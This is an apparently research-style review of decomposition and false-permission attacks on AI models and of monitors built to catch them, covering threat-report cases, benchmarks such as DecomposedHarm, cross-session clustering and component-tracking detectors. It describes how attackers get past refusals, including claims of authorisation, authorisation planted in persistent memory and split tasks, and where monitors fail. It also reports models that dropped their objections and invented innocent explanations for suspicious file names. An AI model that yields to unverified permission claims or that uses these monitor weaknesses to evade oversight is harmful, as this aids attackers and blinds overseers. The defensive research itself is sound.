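OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) reported bans on accounts connected to several suspected schemes to get IT jobs by deception. The people behind the accounts had used OpenAI's models to produce supporting materials. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) lists employment fraud among the cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report, and North Korean operatives among the people involved.

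A model can help such an applicant with the CV, the interview and then the job itself. Honest applicants ask for the same help. The fraud lies in who the applicant is, so the whole task looks as innocent as its parts. A model would probably help with the entire application in one request, so the applicant gains nothing by splitting it.

Influence operations can also split their work into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. An article for a fake journalist may read like any other article, and the model cannot check the byline.

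Police said that the man responsible for the explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing. A decomposition attack produces separate questions that each look innocent, but people also ask separate questions when they look things up as they need them. To show that he was trying to avoid a refusal, we would need further evidence, such as an earlier request that ChatGPT had declined.

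### False claims of permission

Cisco Talos analysed prompt logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which hackers had exposed by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. Most of the attackers used a simpler method than splitting tasks. Usually they said that they were allowed to do what they were asking for, and the model complied.

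Talos's ten case studies fit this description. Six involve a claim of permission or ownership that the model couldn't verify, and at least some of these claims were clearly false. Only Hephaestus is a detailed example of splitting. In another case, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, and the remaining two don't show anyone getting past a refusal. Talos also lists splitting across sessions and files as an effective method in general, so it presumably saw more examples than it describes, but it doesn't say how many.

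The models could be easy to persuade. In one case, a model objected that a plan for mass emails came close to phishing, but it withdrew the objection when the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's own website. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

Another attacker saved a blanket claim of authorisation in a model's persistent memory, so every new session began with it. This gave the model the same false context each time, whereas attackers who split a task start new sessions to remove context. The two methods can be used together, as they were in the Claude Code campaign.

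The categories also overlap in less deliberate ways. A person with little programming knowledge told a model that they were testing the defences of their own home network, and gradually had it build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected more and more as the real purpose became clear, but it had already supplied a working tool. The attacker lied about the purpose to start the project, and the harm emerged over many steps, but nothing suggests that they had planned the steps to avoid a refusal.

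Claims of permission don't always succeed. Talos recorded several conversations in which models asked for proof of authorisation before they would continue. In the BOSSAI case, commercial models repeatedly asked the operator for proof that the work was legal, and refused when none arrived. Acronis points out that a forged document might have changed their response.

Talos gives simple ownership claims more prominence than task splitting, but news coverage can give a different impression. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions the ownership claims but puts splitting in the headline and opening sentence.

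False or unverified claims of permission are therefore probably the most common way attackers got past refusals in the published cases. But the attackers in the Talos sample were careless enough to expose their own records, so they may have been less likely to plan a careful decomposition. A false claim is also easy to spot in a log because it appears in a single message, whereas an analyst has to piece a split task together. The true difference could be smaller than six cases to one.

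Ordinary step-by-step work may be more common than either method, since people normally use these tools that way. Analysts have little reason to count it in threat reports, because it isn't a method of evasion.

### Open models and resold access

Some attackers avoid refusals by using models that don't refuse. A Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos study spent a long time trying to get a model with safeguards to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The hacker then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The BOSSAI operator had less success with local models, which made mistakes and needed more computing power than was available. These cases fit the earlier conclusion that splitting is worthwhile only when the task is too hard for the open models an attacker can run.

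In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. With resold access, the provider can't easily tell who is using the model, and a banned customer can move to another account, but the model refuses as much as it did before.

Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who spent a month attacking political organisations using stolen access keys. The attacker's software rotated the keys, which mixed the harmful traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. The attacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

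Resellers also make it harder to work out which requests belong together. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated the account as one person would combine their requests. Other resellers keep replacing the stolen keys behind their service, so one customer's requests may be spread over many accounts even if the customer isn't trying to split a task.

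Customers can't be sure what they are buying either. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their login details.

### What threat reports leave out

Companies often report how many accounts or groups they stopped, but these counts don't measure how common splitting is. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. That figure describes what the attackers wanted. To estimate how common splitting is, we would also need to know how they asked for it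 and how many other attackers Anthropic missed.

The same study concludes that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. This suggests that the most dangerous attackers are also the best equipped to split a task. But attackers can coordinate many agents without hiding anything from them, so the finding doesn't measure decomposition attacks.

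Published cases probably over-represent attackers who split their work badly. For example, the Iranian malware developer made many openly malicious requests, and each one gave Anthropic a chance to notice.

A developer also loses track of work that leaves its service. Anthropic acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the Yemeni weapons program, and that it can't follow influence operations directly once they publish their material. The Talos logs are valuable partly because they came from the attackers' computers and include tools from several companies. However, they only show what a few attackers asked for, not how many similar requests the companies blocked.

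The reports are often vague about how operations were detected, which makes them less useful for designing monitors. A tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. A single blocked request exposed the virus-research platform. For the Yemeni group, which split its work most carefully, Anthropic mentions only an internal investigation, so readers can't tell whether the company connected several harmless-looking sessions or noticed one incriminating request.

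## Monitors that read the whole conversation

The simplest defense against a decomposition attack within one session is a monitor that reads the whole conversation. After each step, this second model estimates how likely the requests so far are to add up to something harmful, and it stops the session if the estimate passes a set threshold. In the robotics example, the monitor would see the questions about batteries, motors and sensors together, unless the user spread them over several sessions or accounts.

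### Sequential monitors

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed this remedy in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They built DecomposedHarm, a set of more than 4,600 tasks covering question answering, image generation and agents. The split versions of its harmful tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87 percent of the time on average, but this figure is now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from 2024.

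Chen and colleagues' sequential monitor reads the user's requests but not the agent's replies. After each request, it estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal. They tried ten models in this role. A small model with well-designed instructions, such as worked examples or a prompt to reason step by step, did better than larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. It defended successfully 93 percent of the time while cutting the cost by 90 percent and the delay by half. These savings matter because a provider would have to run the monitor on every request.

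An attacker can also hide the subtasks among unrelated harmless requests. Chen and colleagues found that this made the goal harder to recognise, though their best monitor still performed well. Pramod and colleagues repeated the experiment with other monitors, inserting a harmless request into about half of the gaps between subtasks. The share of attacks caught fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. However, random requests may not hide an attack well, because a monitor that reads the whole conversation can ignore them.

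In DecomposedHarm, a flag counts as a success if it comes at or before the subtask that makes the goal achievable. A monitor that flags the first request therefore gets full credit, even if nothing in that request was suspicious.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues designed their October 2026 benchmark to measure timing as well as detection. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm and used Google's open model Gemma 4 to write the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Including prompt injections and other variants, they produced about 6,200 transcripts and used them to compare 17 monitor configurations.

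In this evaluation, a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. Later flags don't count because a real monitor would interrupt the session at the first one.

In one transcript, an agent helps someone steal a company's financial records. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, but an unsent draft does no harm, so the window for a timely first flag opens only at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The window closes at message 68, when the agent sends the stolen records to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would be too early, because the agent has only said that it will search for public information, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to save the records. This window is 44 messages long, while the median for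 split tasks is 10.

The table shows results for four monitors, all run on Gemma 4. The two middle columns give each monitor's best result while flagging at most 10 percent of harmless conversations.

| Monitor | AUC, split tasks | Attacks flagged (%) | First flag in window (%) | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message only | 0.90 | 78.4 | 33.4 | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation, judging intent | 0.96 | 95.6 | 16.6 | 0.52 |
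| Whole conversation, judging the latest action | 0.95 | 94.3 | 43.3 | 0.99 |
| Selected quotations | 0.95 | 93.2 | 49.5 | 0.99 |

The last monitor calls the model twice. The first call picks out quotations relevant to whether the agent is behaving suspiciously, and the second scores those quotations without access to the rest of the conversation.

Reading the whole conversation raises the AUC only from 0.90 to about 0.95, but it cuts the share of attacks that the monitor misses from about 22 percent to about 5 percent. The AUC also improved on all nine models that ran both the first and the second monitor.

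A monitor that reads one message at a time does surprisingly well here, given that guard models let through about 97 percent of the subtasks in DecompBench. One likely reason is that the monitor reads the agent's messages, while the guard models were given only the user's requests. The transcripts may also be easier. In about nine-tenths of the harmful ones, a model that labelled them found an action that was harmful in itself, so few are decompositions in the strictest sense.

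### Early flags

Even the best monitor in the table placed its first flag inside the window only about half the time. Almost all the other flags on attacks came too early.

The timing figures are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold to give the best timing on the test data. When they instead set the thresholds beforehand on separate harmless conversations, the figure fell to 37.8 percent for the monitor that uses quotations and to 21.4 percent for the one that judges the latest action in context. It stayed at 33.4 percent for the monitor that reads a single message. So reading more of the conversation can make the timing worse, probably because the monitor finds grounds for suspicion sooner.

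The monitor that judges intent does poorly partly because of how it is scored. It often flags the user's request immediately before the agent commits to the harmful action. That flag counts as mistimed because it comes one message before the window opens, though a provider would have no reason to object to it. If only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages count, the share of well-timed flags rises from 16.6 to 41.0 percent.

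Many of the other early flags also seem reasonable. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as writing a deceptive message or looking for someone's password. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and only one had no real basis. The position of the window is also uncertain. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same opening message in 27.

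*PreAct-Bench* (2026), by contrast, tests whether monitors can give the early warnings that would count as premature under the harm window. It contains 1,000 action sequences, half of which end in something unethical, and the monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

Which view is right depends on what happens after a flag. If it ends the session, flagging preparation would annoy a company's security team drafting a practice phishing email for its own staff. If it only makes the monitor watch more closely, an early flag does little harm and could leave time to prevent the attack. The false-positive rates in Pramod and colleagues' test may not reflect how often a monitor would flag legitimate work like the security team's, because the test's harmless conversations are ordinary tasks that may include little of it.

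Some current models predict harm from early steps fairly well, though the task is difficult. *PreAct-Bench* reports F1 scores, which combine the share of unethical sequences caught with the share of flags that are correct. Flagging every sequence would score 0.67. GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 and human annotators scored 0.91, though the researchers had removed annotators who scored below 0.3. The guard models scored between 0.18 and 0.26 because they missed most of the unethical sequences.

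A higher F1 score doesn't always mean a more useful monitor. The open model Gemma 3 27B scored 0.84, slightly higher than GPT-5.4, and missed 14 percent of the unethical sequences. But if 8 percent of sequences were unethical, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5.4 missed 31 percent but raised no false alarms, so most providers would surely prefer it.

The same study suggests that DecomposedHarm is relatively easy for monitors because some of its steps look problematic. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.86 on DecomposedHarm's test set and 0.73 on the new one.

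### When the agent is about to refuse

Pramod and colleagues also tested what monitors do when the agent recognises the attack in time. They copied 548 harmful conversations up to the point where the agent first committed to something harmful, then added a refusal. The monitor that judges intent flagged about 95 percent of these conversations, compared with 47 percent for the one that judges the latest action and 28 percent for the one that reads a single message.

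Most of these are the same early flags as before. Up to the refusal, the conversation is identical to one in which the agent goes ahead, so a monitor that reacts to the preparation flags it before the agent refuses.

The monitor that judges intent also gave refusals a high score, averaging 9.3 out of 10. It is instructed to rate how malicious the tasks are when taken together, and it treats a refusal as confirmation of malice because refusals usually name the concern, for example by saying that the requests look like fraud. The monitors that judge actions gave refusals the lowest possible score, since declining to help is harmless.

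Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives, because reviewers spend time on them even though the agent would have prevented the harm anyway. That standard is fair for a monitor used only to stop the agent. But a flag on a refused attack could be very useful to a provider trying to find attackers, because the user did make the requests and may well try again in a new session with better-disguised ones.

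### Judging actions and judging intentions

The two kinds of monitor differ most on prompt injections. Every injection transcript in the benchmark contains a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, even the harmless transcripts, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the text reacts to the planted instruction whether or not the agent obeys it, so its AUC on Gemma 4 was 0.52, little better than chance. A monitor that judges what the agent does can detect whether it obeyed, and reached an AUC of 0.99.

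Pramod and colleagues checked this with one of Chen and colleagues' prompts. They had the monitor read the agent's messages as well, and asked it about the agent's latest action instead of the purpose of the requests. On injections, the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4 as the monitor and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

Judging actions has no such advantage on split tasks, where its AUC was 0.008 lower than for judging intent. But it lets one monitor handle both kinds of attack, which is useful because a provider can't know in advance which kind it will face. The benchmark contains few of the better decompositions, in which no action looks wrong, and judging actions may be less effective against those.

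### Cost, length and false alarms

In a conversation of 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything after each message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text, more than 15 times as much as one that reads each message once. The provider can reduce the computation by storing the results of earlier processing or by monitoring only the agent's messages.

Small models can also be useful monitors. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had an AUC of 0.94 on split tasks when judging intent, compared with 0.96 for the 27-billion-parameter version. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that a cheap monitor can be effective.

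Their advice on instructions transfers less well. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the monitor write 38 to 113 times as much text on Qwen3.6 and slightly lowered its AUC, though it helped slightly on Gemma 4. When the prompts included worked examples, Gemma 4 gave so many harmless conversations the maximum score that no threshold could keep false positives within 10 percent. A provider would need to retest the instructions whenever it changed the monitoring model.

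Long conversations can cause a sharper decline. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven monitors were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. The study also confirmed the limit set by missing information. When the transcript contained nothing to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, accuracy stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent at every length.

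Because attacks are rare, false alarms are probably the largest practical obstacle. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack and a monitor catches 95.6 percent of attacks but also flags 10 percent of harmless conversations, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations will be attacks. Pramod and colleagues report that when they limited false alarms to 2 percent of harmless conversations instead of 10, five of six combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because even the strictest setting that flagged anything exceeded the limit.

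Tests on generated transcripts may also overstate how well monitors work. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested classifiers that read whole chat conversations. Llama Guard 3 was nearly perfect on synthetic conversations, but its AUC was only 0.70 on conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model, still scored 0.997 on the human-written ones, so the drop isn't inevitable.

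There is little evidence on how well these monitors work against attackers who adapt to them. Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 reword the agent's comments in 40 split-task transcripts to avoid detection, and at most two transcripts escaped. This is weak evidence that the monitors are robust, because a real attacker writes the user's requests and can influence the agent's actions, and Gemma couldn't change either.

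### Classifiers in use

AI companies already run classifiers that use the context of a conversation. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's responses, so neither covered both sides of the exchange. Attackers got past it by scattering fragments of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in code words.

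*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement called an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then reads the response as the model writes it, together with the preceding conversation. A code word that looks innocent in the response is easier to recognise alongside the prompt that defined it.

People paid to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old version and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate per query fell by more than half, but with only two found in the new version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

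Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so the final system has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula that uses the guarded model's internal activations to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1 percent more computation.

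A flag rate of 0.05 percent is far below the 10 percent that Pramod and colleagues allowed, though one figure counts queries and the other counts conversations. The rate is lower partly because the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is not designed to flag an agent that is falsifying a company's accounts, for example.

The probe also looks for harmful content that has already appeared, rather than predicting where a conversation is going. Cunningham and colleagues designed its training so that it can rate the harmless beginning of an exchange as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. This avoids most of the premature flags that the other monitors raised. But in a careful decomposition attack, the attacker combines the answers elsewhere, so the forbidden content may never appear in any exchange.

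The classifier should therefore work better against attackers who make the model reassemble the pieces, since the reassembled result then appears in the conversation. Those attacks also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent. Plainly worded subtasks don't have this effect.

The attackers in the final test spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence that the system resists jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about splitting, because the graders looked for detailed answers to the forbidden questions, and someone collecting permissible fragments never asks for those.

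OpenAI also combines refusal training with classifiers. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that detect hacking from the model's activations. For GPT-6 Astra, the company improved its safeguards' ability to use context from other conversations, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

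## Monitors that link sessions and accounts

To catch an attack spread over several sessions, a monitor has to link the requests that belong together, either by account or by content. An attacker can get around account links by opening more accounts. Content links work across any number of accounts, but they also connect unrelated users who ask about the same subject.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

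The simplest record of a user is a window of their latest requests. In 2025, Brown and colleagues tried windows of fewer than 100 requests. These worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but enough harmless requests will push the earlier pieces of an attack out of the window.

They therefore built a buffer that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are. To score each request for harmfulness, they trained a version of Llama Guard 3 on example attacks. When a new request arrives, a judging model reads the stored ones, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the service refuses everything the user sends from then on. This takes fairly little computation, since it needs only a short list and one extra model call.

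The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. With Llama 3 70B as the judging model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model is probably better at noticing how the items on a list fit together. Some improvement is expected even without that ability, since weak evidence adds up.

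Harmless requests can still crowd the pieces out of the buffer, because the scoring model is poor at telling them apart. Suppose 40 of a user's 400 requests are pieces of an attack. Suppose too that the scoring model has an AUC of 0.76 and that its scores for both kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width. The buffer would then hold about 11 pieces and 19 harmless requests. If only 4 of the 400 were pieces, it would hold about one, and the judging model would have almost nothing to connect. In the experiments, adding harmless requests considerably raised every classifier's false-positive rate.

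A basic weakness of this design is that it keeps or discards each request based on how harmful that request looks on its own, so it can discard the harmless-looking pieces it is meant to catch.

### Short histories and full ones

Some models can now read a million tokens at once, so a monitor might not need to discard most of a user's history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared short and full histories on CSTM-Bench, a set of 54 scenarios. Each has about 20 sessions with an agent that has a defined job, such as customer support. In 26 scenarios an attack is spread across the sessions, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack when the sessions are read together. Some of the attacks plant instructions in an agent's memory instead of splitting a task, so the results concern cross-session attacks in general.

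Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the monitor, read each session separately, the complete log of requests, or a compressed history of the 50 entries that a ranking program had rated most unusual. Another model then reworded the sessions that the session-by-session monitor had flagged until that monitor accepted most of them, and Azarafrooz repeated the test.

| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, original wording (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) |
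|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The complete log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The compressed history | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The complete log never filled more than 15 percent of the space the model can read, so the monitor had access to the attacks it missed. Azarafrooz thinks that the mass of harmless requests diluted the evidence. In six of the reworded scenarios, at least one session still looked suspicious by itself, but the monitor that read the whole log missed the attack. Reading the full log did expose five of the 12 reworded attacks that the session-by-session monitor missed.

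The compressed history did best after the rewording, but it beat the session-by-session monitor by only five scenarios. Azarafrooz warns that the samples are too small for any of the figures to be more than a rough indication. The rewording was also aimed at the session-by-session monitor, which partly explains that monitor's decline. All the models came from Anthropic, and nobody tuned their instructions.

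A compressed history may also take more compute to process than its length suggests, because a model can reuse its earlier computation only up to the first changed entry. On average, just 44 percent of the ordered list stayed unchanged from one check to the next.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues presented a monitor that groups requests regardless of account, to catch attackers who switch accounts. A standard monitor first gives each new request, together with its conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An embedding model then turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.

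The system keeps earlier traffic in clusters, each with a centre that represents its contents. It compares the new vector *e* with every centre *c*ⱼ and picks the cluster with the largest product *e* · *c*ⱼ. If that product is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Comparing a request with centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. With a million conversations in 10,000 clusters, for example, it takes a hundredth of the comparisons.

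Most requests then go through without further checks. A judging model examines a request only if the request is fairly suspicious itself or if its cluster has gathered enough suspicious material. To assess the cluster, the system adds up the highest few scores and compares the total with a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the system adds up four scores, four requests that each score 0.55 would trigger a review, although none would attract much attention alone. The judging model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious entries in the cluster, then allows or refuses the request. It is instructed to treat a pattern across several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. For about 99 percent of requests, the whole procedure added almost no delay.

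Brown and colleagues compared this monitor with the standard one on their distributed attacks, hidden among harmless traffic from coding and web agents. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini, so the comparison shows what the linking adds. With ten times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, the clustering monitor caught 81.1 to 87.2 percent of campaigns, depending on its settings, and wrongly refused something in 2.35 to 3.09 percent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75.0 percent at a similar false-positive rate.

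With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the clustering monitor caught 65.8 percent of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent, against 55 percent for the standard monitor. At a false-positive rate of 4.30 percent, the clustering monitor caught 85.0 percent of campaigns, while the standard monitor needed a rate of 9.01 percent to catch as many. On a measure of the slowest detections, the clustering monitor also reduced the number of harmful steps before a flag from 37.2 to 25.4, though 25.4 steps is still late in an attack.

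These gains are useful but moderate. The test used 50 attack tasks, so a difference of 11 percentage points is five or six tasks. Even in the harder test, attacks made up about one conversation in a hundred, and they are surely much rarer on a real service.

The method also works only if the pieces of an attack resemble one another. Subtasks from one security exercise concern the same practice system, which probably leaves common traces in the text even when the orchestrator disguises their purpose. But questions about batteries, motors and sensors from a single attack might well end up in three different clusters. An honest person may also receive a refusal if their request lands in a cluster that strangers' requests have made suspicious.

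### Two months of attacks on the clustering monitor

Six red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent two months testing successive versions of this monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Unlike real attackers, they could read the monitor's scores and cluster assignments and clear its memory, which made the test unusually severe in these respects.

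Brown and colleagues found that related requests were sometimes split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. They responded by letting the monitor consult several related clusters at once, removing duplicates, and ranking the stored requests by how suspicious they looked.

The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which red teamers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 (82 percent) in which they tried to deceive the judging model directly. Neither figure covers the distributed attacks that the monitor was built for. The exercise also shaped the final design, so it can't show how well that design would work against new attackers. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who disguises the subtasks carefully can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

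Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for a jailbreak that works try many variants, often from different accounts, and each variant adds to the same cluster. The monitor flagged more requests as related activity built up across sessions, whereas extra length within a single conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

### Searching for requests with the same goal

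In August 2026, Liao and colleagues tried to link the pieces of a split task even when they don't resemble one another. Ordinary embedding models place texts close together when they have similar meanings. The team retrained a small one, with 22 million parameters, to place requests close together when they serve the same goal.

Each training batch contained 256 goals with two requests for each. For a pair of requests *x* and *x*′ with the same goal, the training reduces

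loss = −log( exp(*s*(*x*, *x*′)/τ) / *Z* ),

where *s* is the similarity of the two vectors and τ is a constant. *Z* adds up the same exponential term for this pair and for pairings of *x* or *x*′ with requests for other goals. The loss falls when the two requests move closer together or when requests for other goals move away. After seeing enough projects, the model should learn that questions about batteries and motors often go together, even though they have few words in common.

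To check a new request, the system searches a bank of past requests for the few most similar ones and gives them all to a judging model. That model infers what single task they might belong to and judges whether that task is harmful. If the requests have no common purpose, the model is supposed to label them harmless.

The training improved the small model's search results. On reworded requests, its top ten results contained 64.9 percent of the true companions, compared with 58.8 percent for the best general-purpose model, which is more than 25 times larger. Given one search result alongside each request, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 49.5 percent of the requests that belonged to harmful tasks. With five results, it recognised 76.5 percent and wrongly flagged 9.0 percent of the harmless requests. Qwen3-14B recognised 58.5 percent and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent.

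Most of the misses in this test came from the judging model, so better searching would not have raised the first figure much. When Liao and colleagues gave Llama five true companions instead of search results, it still recognised only 77.5 percent, though it made fewer false alarms.

However, the search in this test was easy because the bank contained only pieces of the test tasks. In the experiment with 50,000 real chatbot queries in the bank, adding pieces of 24 competing tasks lowered the share of searches that ranked a companion first only from 95.7 to 91.0 percent. Look-alike requests with other purposes lowered this share much more, especially for the harmful tasks that a monitor needs to catch. With both kinds of distraction present, five search models ranked a true companion first for 88.0 to 95.7 percent of the harmless tasks' pieces but for only 51.3 to 62.2 percent of the harmful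 tasks' pieces.

The look-alikes were unusually difficult because Liao and colleagues chose the nearest wrong answers according to their own model. But people do ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects that sound like harmful ones, as with the locksmith and the burglar. A mistaken search can also harm an honest user if the judging model treats unrelated requests as a plot. The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because the researchers didn't run the judging model on search results from the 50,000 real queries.

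The tests also don't show how early the system would catch an attack. For each test request, the bank already contained all the other pieces of the task, including those an attacker would send later. On a real service, the bank would contain none of the other pieces when the first one arrived. Liao and colleagues describe their method as a way to select cases for closer attention and leave thresholds and decision rules to whoever deploys it.

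### Recording what each user has obtained

Magnet, which Isak and Dressman also published in August 2026, goes back to linking requests by account but keeps a different kind of record. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads what the assistant produced and marks which components it supplied. Each session *j* becomes a row of zeros and ones, *v*ⱼ, and the user's record is

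*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ,

where ∨ means "or". A component is in the record if any session supplied it. Suppose the provider wanted to know who could build the robot, and an expert had listed a battery design, a motor calculation and a sensor calibration as its components.

| Session | What the assistant supplied | Record of the session | User's record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battery design | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
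| 2 | Cake recipe | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 3 | Another battery design | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 4 | Motor calculation | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 5 | Sensor calibration | 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

The provider chooses what fraction of the components triggers a flag. A threshold of two-thirds would flag this user after session 4, and requiring every component would flag them after session 5. The cake recipe and the second battery design don't change the fraction, so an attacker can't lower it by adding harmless sessions. The flag also lists which components the user has and which are missing, so a reviewer can check it.

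Magnet reads only the assistant's output, so a user's false claim of permission doesn't enter the record. This is an advantage because such claims appear often in threat reports. But Magnet can't distinguish a legitimate security tester from an attacker who obtains the same components. It also keeps no record of refused requests, which can be good evidence of what a user is trying to do.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately, and the other used a compressed history of the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of known attacks. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives percentages for precision (the share of flags that were correct), recall (the share of attacks caught) and F1, which combines the two. Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1.

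| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2 | 44.6 | 61.0 |
| Compressed history | 94.5 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| Magnet | 95.5 | 75.0 | 84.0 |

Linking sessions clearly helped, but Magnet's lead over the compressed history is tiny and could easily be due to chance. Isak and Dressman describe the test set as balanced, and the percentages exactly fit 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If those were the counts, Magnet caught 126 attacks with 6 false alarms, and the compressed history caught 121 with 7.

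Isak and Dressman argue that the compressed history is also easier to defeat, since repeated messages can fill its 20 places. When they copied the messages of one session 25 times, the compressed history's recall fell from 59 to 43 percent, while Magnet's fell from 73 to 66 percent. Results with fewer copies were erratic. With 15, the compressed history caught 71 percent and Magnet 62 percent. Copies can't remove anything from Magnet's record, so its recall should not have fallen. Either the results vary by around ten points from run to run, or the longer sessions caused errors by the model that fills in the record. The argument is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the three detectors.

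The test also favoured Magnet in other ways. The attacks pursued only two goals, both on the experts' lists, and Magnet can't flag an attack that nobody has listed. Each attacker used one account and didn't try to avoid the detector. The harmless scenarios were ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks, so the test provides little evidence about whether Magnet would wrongly flag professionals whose work calls for the listed components.

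The record also never shrinks, so honest users can eventually accumulate every component of an attack. Suppose an attack has five components and each session of an honest user has a 1 in 200 chance of supplying any given one, independently of the others. After 20 sessions, fewer than 1 honest user in 100,000 would have all five. After 500 sessions, about 65 percent would. A provider could delete old entries, but then an attacker could wait for the deletions. It could also list more specific components, which honest users would rarely obtain, but an attacker might be able to replace them with something similar.

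### What each design takes for granted

| Design | Links requests by | Prior knowledge of attacks | Harmless material in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user buffer | Account | Example attacks to train the scoring model | Simulated users with up to 400 requests |
| Live clustering | Similar content | A written policy | 10 or 100 times as much as the attack traffic |
| Trained search | Shared goal | Examples of split tasks | 903 requests, alongside 1,102 harmful ones |
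| Magnet | Account | A list of components for every attack | Ordinary chats and failed attacks |

The published figures can't be used to rank these designs, because each study used its own attacks and mix of traffic. Each design's assumptions are a better guide to where it might work.

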